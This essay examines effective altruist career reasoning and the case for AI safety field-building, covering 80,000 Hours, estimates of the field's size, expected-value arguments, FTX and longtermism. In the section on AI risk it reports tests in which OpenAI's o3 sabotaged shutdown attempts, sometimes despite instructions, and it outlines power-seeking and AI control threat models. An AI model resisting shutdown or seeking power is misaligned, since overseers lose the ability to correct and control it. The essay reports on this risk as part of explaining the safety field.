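# Doing the most good with a career in AI safety: effective altruist reasoning and the case for enabling others

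## Effective altruism, its career advice and the AI safety field

Effective altruism is a movement and body of thought about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given amount of time or money. Its first members mostly asked how much money a comfortable person should give away, and to whom. In 2011 some of them began to ask how to do the most good with a career. Their career advice has since led many people into AI safety, meaning research, policy and other work to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI. The advice includes the claim that someone who recruits, trains, funds or manages other people may reduce the risk more than someone who does the research or drafts the policy.

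### From charity to careers

Much of the moral groundwork for effective altruism comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries owe similar help to strangers dying of hunger abroad, up to the point where giving more would require them to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance.

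Some charities achieve far more than others with the same money, and Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell in 2007 to identify them. Its staff estimate how much good a further donation to a charity would do, and they publish recommendations. In Oxford in 2009, the philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income, usually 10%, to effective charities.

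80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind much of the advice, grew out of the same Oxford circle. Benjamin Todd, one of its two founders, was an undergraduate in physics and philosophy when he heard Ord speak about how much more good the best charities do. He signed the pledge about a week later. In an interview, *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), he recalled that he then volunteered to give a talk on what those ideas meant for choosing a career, and found that William MacAskill was planning the same talk. They gave it together in early 2011 to just over twenty people. About six of them made large changes to their careers over the following years, and some of the audience urged the speakers to start an organisation. Volunteers ran 80,000 Hours for a year before it hired full-time staff in 2012, which is probably why some accounts date its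 founding to 2012.

80,000 Hours is named after the number of working hours in a typical career (40 years × 50 weeks × 40 hours). It concludes that a person's career is very likely to be their best opportunity to make a difference. Its staff accept that AI could shorten careers, perhaps by automating most jobs, but want people with only 40,000 or 20,000 hours left to use those well too.

The organisation now has more than 50 full-time staff, who write career guides, make a podcast and videos, run a job board and advise people one to one, all for free. In 2025 it turned most of its effort to AI. By early 2026 it had advised over 7,500 people individually, and more than 3,000 people had reported significantly changing their career plans because of it. These self-reports are good evidence that people credit the advice, but weaker evidence of what they would have done without it.

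### The jobs inside AI safety

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* defines AI safety as any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, technical or not. A good part of this work is computer science. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists fourteen ways to contribute, including journalism, forecasting, computer security and working as executive assistant to someone doing important work in the area.

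Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to check whether they do. Some work on interpretability, finding out which computations inside a model produce its answers. Others run evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or whether it will deceive the people supervising it. Policy staff design rules for AI companies, advise legislators and officials, or join government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Communicators explain the risks to the public and to decision makers, in newspapers, podcasts and videos.

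Other people support this work. Operations staff handle hiring, contracts, payroll and events. Grantmakers decide which projects receive philanthropic money, and the more active ones also look for people to start projects that nobody has proposed. Training programmes, which take in anyone from first-year students to mid-career professionals, need curriculum writers, teachers, mentors and organisers.

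### Doing the work and helping others do it

Direct work is work on the problem itself, such as testing a new method for catching deceptive behaviour in a language model, or drafting an AI bill as an adviser in a senator's office. Field-building brings people into the field or makes those already in it more productive; other writers call it capacity-building, movement-building or meta work. Someone who runs a policy fellowship, choosing the fellows and matching them with mentors, is a field-builder. 80,000 Hours also includes grantmaking, career advice, managing researchers and public communication in this category.

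A third option is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The idea brought 80,000 Hours coverage from the BBC when it was new and remained part of its reputation for years. According to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, an entry on the movement's main discussion site, the organisation stressed earning to give early on and has favoured direct work since about 2015. But Todd told Wiblin and colleagues that the first lecture had already covered research, advocacy and government jobs that might do more good than donating. Todd himself nearly earned to give, since he had an offer from an investment firm when 80,000 Hours was starting up. He turned it down because of what he calls the multiplier argument, that helping even one other person a year into a high-impact career would achieve more than he could alone.

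Another consideration for people early in their careers is career capital, meaning the skills, connections, reputation and savings that let a person do more later. For example, a graduate who plans to run a charity might first spend two years at a consulting firm to learn management. Todd thought readers had given this example too much weight. He described someone choosing between consulting and a realistic chance of becoming a television magician in India, and judged magic the better bet even for career capital, because success there would be rarer and would teach the person how to build an audience in a very large country.

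The line between direct work and field-building is blurred. A professor who spends most of the week on research may still train dozens of students, some of whom go on to run their own laboratories. The people who drafted SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, were doing policy work, but 80,000 Hours thinks the debate over the bill was probably many policymakers' first exposure to AI safety. It sensibly adds that direct work builds the field only if the person attends to that side of the job. An academic with no interest in mentoring, for example, will not develop much talent. Operations roles are also hard to classify. A good head of operations at a research institute makes every researcher there more productive, which fits the definition of field-building, but the job is meant to serve one institute, not the whole field.

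### The organisations that recur

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. It also funds causes unrelated to AI, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to direct roughly that much from Good Ventures, their main funding partner, to AI alone in 2026.

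MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. It began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs in the field. Constellation runs a shared workspace where people from different organisations work and hold events. Kairos supports AI safety groups at universities, partly through a fellowship for the students who organise them. Redwood Research, by contrast, does direct work. It is a small research organisation, founded in 2021, that specialises in AI control, meaning methods for getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if the system is trying to cause harm.

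Several of these organisations have financial ties to each other. Asya Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, and in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* she names MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation and 80,000 Hours among the projects it has funded. 80,000 Hours says Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Much of the published case for field-building therefore comes from people who pay for it or whose salaries depend on it. Readers have reason to check their arguments, but also to take them seriously, because these people know the field better than almost anyone else.

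### How many people work on AI safety

80,000 Hours says that only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025, which it describes as growth of 3000% in eight years. Nobody disputes that the field grew a great deal, but the 2017 and 2025 figures come from different people and may not count the same thing.

The later number comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed the AI safety organisations he could find and estimated the full-time equivalents at each (two half-time employees count as one). His totals were about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. The 2017 number comes from Todd and may cover researchers only. McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*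 (2022), cites Todd's estimate that the field had about 100 researchers in 2022, up from about 30 in 2017. If the "few dozen" are those 30 researchers, they should be compared with the 600 technical staff of 2025, which gives about twentyfold growth rather than the thirtyfold implied by the headline.

These figures are all rough. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Some guesses are probably too high. His non-technical list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study AI's effects on society in general rather than concentrating on catastrophic risk. Other guesses look low. He counted 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, but one reader replied that the team had more than 40. He also acknowledged that people who spend only part of their time on safety could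 add considerably to the total. Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards and inferred that the current technical count might be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to a longer list of organisations and partly to a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. That assumption inflates the figures for the early years, so his curve is a poor guide to how fast the field grew in the 2010s.

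Earlier estimates were no more certain. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500.

In February 2026, Qureshi (2026) wrote in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours, that "only a few thousand people" were focused on the most important challenges from AI. A month later, Olson (2026) suggested in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Both figures could be about right, because Olson was estimating how AI companies staff their safety work, while Qureshi's category also includes governments, universities and charities. Neither is close enough in scope to McAleese's count to show how much the field grew after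 2025. The field has very likely kept growing, since Kairos and Constellation estimate that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, though many of them will not end up in permanent jobs.

McAleese's total of 1,100 people is least useful for separating direct work from field-building. He counts MATS and Constellation as technical research, with 20 and 18 full-time equivalents, although MATS trains researchers and Constellation hosts them. His published tables leave out BlueDot Impact, Kairos and 80,000 Hours. The total therefore includes both people who do the work and people who help others do it, in unknown proportions. A newcomer who wants to reduce the risk from AI has to choose which of these groups to join.

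## The argument for choosing a career that does the most good

Effective altruists state their argument about careers in many ways, but most versions fit into five lines.

1. We have reason to do more good rather than less.
2. For most people, a career is the largest resource they have for doing good.
3. Careers differ greatly in how much good they do.
4. People can foresee those differences well enough to act on them.
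5. So the expected good of each career should guide the choice.

"Expected" here refers to expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A job with one chance in ten of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 100 lives, so it ranks above a job that is certain to save 60. The five lines don't mention AI, and they apply just as well to someone choosing between work on malaria and work on factory farming.

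### How strong is the "should"?

The conclusion can be read as a duty, so that anyone who takes a less useful career than they could have is acting wrongly. It can also describe a personal aim. Anyone who has decided to do as much good as possible ought to compare careers by their expected good, just as someone who wants to get rich ought to compare salaries. On the mildest reading, expected good is one consideration to weigh against pay, family, enjoyment and other moral commitments.

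Singer asserts that we have a duty to help others. His 1972 essay was about money for famine relief, but its principle covers anything bad that we can prevent, so it also applies to working time. He also offered a milder version, which lets people stop once helping would mean sacrificing anything morally significant, even if what is at stake for others matters more. Under both versions, comfortable people who do nothing are doing wrong.

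In "The Definition of Effective Altruism" (2019), MacAskill describes effective altruism as the project of working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, then using the findings to improve the world. He makes no claim about how much anyone must put into it.

80,000 Hours writes for people who already want to make a difference. In a 2023 interview with Toby Ord for the organisation, Rob Wiblin, then its head of research, described large benefits to other people as good to provide but not mandatory, and left room for other moral concerns. That means the organisation agrees with MacAskill about duty, and is close to the mildest reading of what to do when doing good conflicts with something else. Ord had read Singer as a student and admired him for giving away a substantial part of his income, but he came to think less about obligation and more about how remarkable it is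 that an ordinary person can save lives.

### Testing the premises

Almost everyone accepts that we have some reason to do more good rather than less. Ord imagines eleven people who will die without help, and a donor who can save either one of them or the other ten. Ord thinks it would be "pretty crazy" to save the one if all eleven could plead with the donor in person. Philosophers often class charity as supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty, and Ord complains that they then tend to treat the choice between good deeds as unimportant. He took the idea that scale matters from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness minus suffering. He isn't a utilitarian himself, and people can accept that saving the ten is better without being utilitarians.

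Career options are harder to compare when they differ in kind. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky, who went on from GiveWell to co-found Open Philanthropy, accepts an apples-to-apples principle that between two similar projects, one should choose the one that helps more people more. He is much less sure that all projects can be compared this way. He doubts that there is one right answer to whether fighting malaria in Africa is better than helping chickens on factory farms, or than raising the odds that many future people get to exist. The argument still holds for someone choosing between two malaria charities, but the career choices that effective altruists care most about are often between fields, where Karnofsky's doubt applies.

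The figure of 80,000 working hours makes the claim that a career is most people's largest resource sound stronger than it is. Ord thinks it is hard to save 100 lives through one's work, but that more than half the people in the UK could do it by giving, if they made a real commitment for the rest of their lives. A nurse who doesn't want to retrain may well do most of her good through regular donations to a charity. One could reply that her donations come out of her wages and so belong to her career, but this defends the claim only by making it nearly true by definition.

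The best numbers for the claim that careers differ greatly come from health programmes. Ord saw a dataset of 108 ways to improve health in poor countries, from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. The median one cost around $300 per year of healthy life. Some were ten times more cost-effective, a few were a hundred times more cost-effective, and the best was about 10,000 times more cost-effective than the worst. Ord grants that errors in the methods probably exaggerate the extremes, but notes that eradicating smallpox was more cost-effective than anything on the list.

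Careers probably also differ widely in how much good they do, but this is an inference from the differences among projects. Someone who moves from an average health charity to an excellent one adds only part of the difference between their results, because a programme's results also depend on its money, medicines and other staff. The closest Ord comes to career data is a remark that some company founders make a million dollars and others a billion.

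The remaining premise, foresight, looks like the weakest. Cholbi (2020), in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, describes Gina, who is finishing a master's degree in biochemistry and has two job offers. One is to do immunology research in a university laboratory, which she would enjoy and which might one day lead to treatments for unpleasant but not deadly diseases. The other is from a company called ChemStart, where she would lobby officials to approve a drug that helps premature babies fight infection and could prolong hundreds of lives a year. Cholbi assumes the lobbying would probably do more good.

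Suppose Gina tries to check. If the drug would save 300 children a year, and her lobbying has a 5% chance of bringing approval forward by a year, the job would save 15 lives in expectation. If the chance is 0.5%, it would save one and a half. Gina has no record of similar cases that would let her tell 5% from 0.5%. The research job is even harder to estimate, because most of its value lies in discoveries nobody has made yet.

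Rough estimates also tend to make the chosen job look better than it is. Suppose a graduate compares ten jobs that would each do exactly 100 units of good, and the errors in her estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 units. On average, the highest of her ten estimates will be about 146, so she will take that job expecting it to do nearly 50% more good than it will. The overestimate grows with the number of jobs she compares and the roughness of her estimates. She can correct for it by moving surprising estimates towards the average and giving weight only to large differences between jobs.

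Expected good can probably sort careers into coarse groups, since a person can often tell a job that does almost nothing for others from one that might do a great deal. Ranking the last few careers on a shortlist is harder, and there Gina's enjoyment of laboratory work may be a better guide than her estimates of expected good, if only because people tend to do well at work they like.

### The objection that a duty would demand too much

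Cholbi argues against what he calls the maximalist view, that we must choose the work that is best overall. His main argument is that choosing a career, like choosing whom to marry, is an identity-based choice, one that settles who we will become. He imagines that Stella adores Truman and wants to marry him. Her family and friends all hope they will marry, so his refusal would devastate far more people than his acceptance would. Truman likes her, but marrying her would make him miserable. Nobody thinks he has to say yes. Cholbi concludes that we should be just as free to choose our careers, apart from those that are wrong in themselves, such as contract killing.

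Cholbi holds individual jobs within a career to a somewhat stricter standard, and he returns to the example of Gina. If she must take the lobbying job because it does more good, she must also take the next one when another life-saving drug comes along, and the one after that, so she might never get back to the laboratory. Cholbi adds that several of her classmates could lobby just as well, so he sees no reason why the burden should fall on her.

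He proposes replacing the maximalist view with one on which improving the world is a collective obligation. Each person owes a fair share, which is what would fall to them if everyone did their part. Gina meets her obligation at the university. The shares need not be equal, since people who have had comfortable lives and a wide choice of work owe more. People who cannot find a useful job can volunteer or donate.

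The argument from identity is partly persuasive. Ord similarly says that ordinary morality contains freedoms as well as prohibitions. For example, a couple may have no children or three without first working out which number is best for the world. Bernard Williams's objection that utilitarianism undermines a person's integrity is related. But the comparison with marriage is imperfect, because a career mostly benefits other people, while most of the benefits of a marriage go to the couple.

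The point about Gina's classmates is a weaker objection to the duty to maximise. If they would do the job just as well, Gina would add little by taking it, and a careful maximiser would not tell her to. The point is therefore a reason to calculate better rather than to reject the duty.

The fair-share view faces a harder problem in a variation on Singer's pond. Suppose two children are drowning and one of the two adults on the bank walks away. If the other adult owes only her fair share, she may save one child and leave the second to drown. Cholbi counts it as a merit of his view that other people's selfishness cannot increase what we owe, but the child left to drown has not been selfish. Cholbi could say that emergencies follow different rules, though Singer would then ask why a child dying of malaria is not an emergency.

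Demandingness is therefore a good objection to the claim that only the best career is permissible. It is a much weaker objection to Singer's milder principle, and Cholbi warns readers in comfortable circumstances that they may owe more than they expect. He also calls choosing to maximise laudable, so his essay gives you no reason to stop if you already aim to do the most good.

### The perils of maximising

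People who adopt the aim freely can still pursue it too hard. In a September 2022 essay, "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous", Karnofsky argued that maximising one thing means giving up anything else that gets in its way, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, and he argued that none of them really knows what that is. At the time he thought most were moderate enough in practice to stay out of trouble. After the events of that November, he said he would make that part of the essay less reassuring.

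Ord explains that the damage comes from pursuing one thing too far. Someone who wants more of one thing starts with the options that deliver a lot of it for little sacrifice, and other parts of life often improve too. A new runner gets fitter and happier as well as faster. The last options add only a little speed and require large sacrifices, such as giving up a career or a marriage for a few seconds. Governments have the same problem with targets. A target for hospital waiting times helps at first, but then managers start to sacrifice the quality of care to meet it.

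Ord compares three options that would save one life, 99 lives and 100 lives. A strict maximiser will insist on saving 100, but Ord thinks the important thing is to avoid the option that saves only one. If saving the hundredth person means lying to colleagues or wrecking one's health, saving 99 is the better choice. Wiblin suggested that effective altruists might talk about doing "most of the good that you can", and Ord's slogan is to strive for excellence rather than perfection.

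This is good advice if the best option is only slightly better than the next, but the differences in Ord's health data were much larger. If three options save one life, 100 lives and 10,000 lives, a person who settles for the middle one gives up 99% of the good they could have done, and doing "most of the good" requires taking the top option. "Good enough" therefore has to mean good enough compared with the best option a person could realistically find, and people who have not looked far cannot know what would qualify. The sensible version of Ord's advice is to search widely for options that are many times better, and to stop trying to improve on the choice once the remaining gains are small.

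Another protection effective altruists can offer is to accept side constraints, which are limits on what a person may do however good the results. On this view, people should do the most good they can without cheating, stealing or violating people's rights. Ord intended effective altruism to work this way, while leaving open exactly which constraints there are and how strongly they bind. This leaves a gap, because someone under pressure will be tempted to settle those questions in their own favour.

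Moral uncertainty supports a similar conclusion. Nobody knows which moral theory is correct, so it is reckless to stake everything on one. A plan to kill a million people to save a million and one comes out one life ahead by simple utilitarian arithmetic, but every other theory condemns it as an atrocity. Someone who gives those theories even modest weight will refuse. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that less than half of him accepts hardcore utilitarianism, so he would allocate less than half of a large pot of money according to it and divide the rest among other worldviews. A funder can do this more easily than a graduate can, because most people have one career at a time, although they can choose a job based on one view of the good and donate based on another.

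Even committed utilitarians have reason not to calculate the consequences of every choice, because they distinguish what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. Someone who asks at every mouthful whether chewing more slowly would make breakfast more enjoyable will probably enjoy it less. Similarly, someone who recalculates whether to keep each promise will often misjudge, usually in their own favor, and others will learn not to rely on them. Ord calls the failure to see this "naive utilitarianism."

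### Double or nothing

The argument's last line refers to expected good, and someone who cares only about expected good is risk-neutral: they are indifferent between saving 100 lives for certain and a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000. In an interview recorded in January 2022, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen tested this attitude with an extreme case. He asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

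One round is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths on average, slightly more than the one Earth we have, so a risk-neutral player accepts. After every win, the expected value of playing again is still 2% higher than that of stopping, so the player keeps accepting.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round is won | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
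| 10 | about 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 50 | about 1 in 420 trillion | about 1.1 quadrillion | 2.69 |

As the bet is repeated, the expected number of Earths keeps rising while the chance of having any falls towards zero. All the expected value comes from one very unlikely string of wins. Most people take this as a sign that risk neutrality is mistaken, at least when everything is at stake.

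The damage comes from staking everything on each round. A gambler who bet 2% of her savings each time at the same odds would very probably grow richer in the long run, although her money would take around 3,500 rounds to double.

Career choices usually look more like small, separate bets. If 1,000 graduates each choose between the two jobs at the start of this section and all take the certain one, they save 60,000 lives. If they all take the long shot, about 100 succeed and save around 100,000 lives in total. As long as their chances of success are independent and the failures do no harm, risk neutrality is a sensible policy for them as a group. A graduate who cares about the total therefore has a good reason to try an ambitious research project or a new charity, even if it will probably fail.

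Large sums of money are different, because a cause can run out of good ways to spend them. Suppose it takes four times the money to do twice the good, so that the good done grows with the square root of the budget. A donor who bets a whole fortune, double or nothing, with a 51% chance of winning then expects to do 0.51 × 1.41 = 0.72 of the good the fortune would do without the bet. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is better than 71%. So someone who is risk-neutral about welfare should still be cautious about money whenever returns diminish, which Ord says people often forget.

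### Sam Bankman-Fried

Cowen was questioning Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire of about thirty. When Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, MacAskill had suggested earning to give. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street, then founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrency themselves. Cowen introduced him as perhaps the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away.

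Bankman-Fried told Conversations with Tyler that he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He was more guarded about the bet on the two Earths, and neither plainly accepted it nor rejected the reasoning behind it. He asked whether the Earths could interact, since the inhabitants of one might have colonised the other anyway, and how anyone could be sure of the odds. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nothing, he answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." The St Petersburg paradox is an old puzzle about a game with infinite expected winnings that nobody would pay much to play.

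FTX collapsed that November. Alameda had been spending FTX customers' deposits. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The court found that customers lost more than $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. Charities that had been counting on his money lost it as well.

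Judge Kaplan evidently knew about the Earth gamble. In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) relayed a report that Kaplan, at the sentencing, described Bankman-Fried as willing to toss a coin over whether life on earth would continue. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, Kaplan also said Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong and "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

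ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentence in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon. His lawyers had objected that the trial judge excluded evidence that he believed FTX could cover its customers' withdrawals. The appeals judges replied that the fraud was complete once he moved the money, however sincerely he meant to return it. Ord had made a similar moral judgment three years earlier, when he said that taking the deposits would have been wrong even if the next trade had made enough to pay everyone back.

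The case isn't enough to refute the whole argument, because nobody has established why he did it. Ord points out that his parents raised him on utilitarianism before he had heard of effective altruism, so he may have reasoned the same way without it. Wiblin leans towards personality and haste as explanations, since other financial firms have had similar scandals with no moral philosophy involved. Pride and shame may also explain a good deal. Ord also thinks the bets were bad by utilitarian standards, so someone who really maximised expected good would have declined them. Effective altruism already had plenty of money, so another billion would have done less good than earlier ones, while a scandal would damage every cause connected with him.

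That defence is correct about the theory, but a sound principle can still be dangerous when someone applies it badly, and the argument's emphasis on scale increases the danger. Ord suggests thinking of character as a multiplier that mostly lies between −1 and +1. In a career that could do 1,000 units of good, someone at 0.4 does 400, while someone at −0.2 does 200 units of harm. A more influential career raises both figures. Ord thinks that earning to give calls for particular care, because money can be used for any purpose and the person earning it may never have to reveal their character. He admits that effective altruists encouraged Bankman-Fried and gave him a good reputation, and that his own unease should perhaps have made him more cautious.

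Bankman-Fried's fraud is good evidence that constraints on the pursuit of good have to be explicit, and that someone who treats them as public relations should not be trusted with a lot of money. It also shows how badly people can misjudge a career's value in advance. In early 2022, many effective altruists would have put his career among the most valuable their advice had ever produced, but it did more harm than good.

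## Why the argument points many people to AI risk

Nobody can estimate the expected good of every job, so effective altruists usually start by comparing the problems people could work on. They look for problems that are large in scale, neglected, and tractable, meaning that extra effort would make progress. Coefficient Giving created this framework, and 80,000 Hours turned it into a formula with help from researchers at Oxford. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the choice of problem may be the biggest factor in how much good a career does.

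### Multiplying the three factors

The formula is a product of three fractions, which the essay *Against neglectedness* writes out in full:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The first fraction is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The units in the middle cancel, leaving the good done by one more person.

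Suppose a disease will kill 10 million people over the next twenty years, 100,000 people work on it, and doubling their number would prevent a fifth of the deaths. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which is 400 million deaths in expectation. In this example, 5,000 people work on preventing it, and doubling their number would remove 1% of the risk, taking it from 5% to 4.95%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

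| Illustrative numbers | Disease | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 100,000 | 4 million |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more effort | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Neglectedness: % more effort from one extra person | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Expected lives saved by one extra person | 20 | 800 |

The AI job comes out 40 times better, even though progress on AI is much harder. But if doubling the effort removed only 0.025% of the risk, the two jobs would be equally good. 80,000 Hours has suggested that doubling the effort might solve 10% to 100% of an easy problem and 1% of one where progress is slow. Nobody has measured how much doubling the effort would reduce AI risk.

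Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa, which could have saved a life for about $300 in the 2000s. Organisations such as Gavi have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. Neglectedness is no advantage where returns don't diminish, and 80,000 Hours accepts that this can happen when fewer than 100 people work on an issue.

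A fortyfold lead is also weaker evidence than it looks, because staff at 80,000 Hours are reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their scores differ by a factor of about 100. The scores sometimes imply a factor of 10,000, which the staff don't believe, partly because a very high score may be a mistake. The way problems are defined can skew the result too. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising parts of global health, so comparing the most promising part of AI safety with all of public health favours AI.

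### How the comparison led to AI

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes how its founders came to prioritise AI. They first moved from problems in rich countries to global health. Government agencies in rich countries will spend over $1 million to save a life, more than 300 times what it costs through the best programmes abroad. The founders then looked at factory farming, which receives far less money than global health, and then at future generations, who can't vote or buy anything. That led them to existential risks, the risks of human extinction or another permanent loss of civilisation's potential. They expect climate change to do enormous damage but think it unlikely to end civilisation, and they have ranked AI first since 2016.

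Their main worry about AI is that people could lose control of it. Companies will probably build very capable systems that pursue long-term goals, and developers can't yet reliably choose what those goals are. Having more resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, so such systems may seek power and may succeed in taking it from humans. Companies may deploy them anyway because the profits would be huge. 80,000 Hours cites early evidence from tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown, but calls the evidence for power-seeking far from definitive.

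The field is still small for a problem of this size, and 80,000 Hours estimates that only tens of people work on many of the risks from AI other than loss of control. But the field has grown, which weakens the argument that it is neglected. One more researcher added about 3% to a field of 30 people in 2017 and adds about 0.1% to a field of 1,000. An extra person does more good now than in 2017 only if scale and tractability together have risen more than thirtyfold. Faster AI progress could account for some of such an increase, but probably not all of it.

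### Future generations and people alive now

Longtermism is the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority of our time. In the simplest version of the argument, Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years and each century has one generation, so a million generations could follow ours. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse to someone who counts only present people, but far worse to a longtermist, because humanity could recover from the first. In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin, 2017), Ord gave reasons to care about the far future that do not depend on adding up happiness. He borrowed Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between generations, in which ours would be the first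 to destroy what it inherited. He also argued from virtue, comparing a civilisation that risks a billion years for the comfort of one century to a person who risks their whole life for one minute.

The other argument for working on AI risk counts only people alive today, as does the figure of 800 lives in the table above. Even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone means 80 million deaths in expectation, so people can care about this risk without a theory about future generations.

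This second route is enough to make AI safety one of the best choices for many people, provided the risk is sizeable and their work can reduce it. Some stronger conclusions require longtermism, such as the claim that AI risk outranks everything else even if each person can do very little about it. If a whole career cut the risk by one billionth, it would save eight lives in expectation among people alive now. A donor could match that for about $24,000, so such a career looks extraordinary only when future generations are counted.

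The two routes also lead to different conclusions about delay. Advanced AI might cure diseases, so slowing it down for ten years could lead to the deaths of many people alive today. A longtermist can accept those deaths in return for a small reduction in extinction risk, but someone who counts only present people needs a much larger reduction.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high estimates of existential risk usually weaken the longtermist case, even though they seem to strengthen it.

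His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, that the risk of catastrophe is the same in every century, and that any catastrophe means extinction. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, makes humanity more likely to reach the next century, but the risk is 20% again in that century and every one after it. The cut is therefore worth a tenth of one century. In general, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* centuries, however high the risk was.

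If people can remove a fixed number of percentage points instead, reducing risk is worth less the higher the risk is. Removing one point is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 2%, and a twentieth as much when it is 20%. Assuming that later centuries will be better than ours raises the value of reducing risk only moderately. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century.

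The longtermist's best reply is that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, and he accepts that it can make the argument work if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. His figures below give the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

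| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die and should try to enjoy the time left.

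Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass soon. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but gives few details of how this would reduce the risk by so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, but his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame technology. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

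However, he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by helping people manage every other risk. That is a big omission for anyone considering AI safety, because if AI did this, people would only have to survive one transition, the arrival of advanced AI. The possibility is speculative, though, since the same technology could create new weapons.

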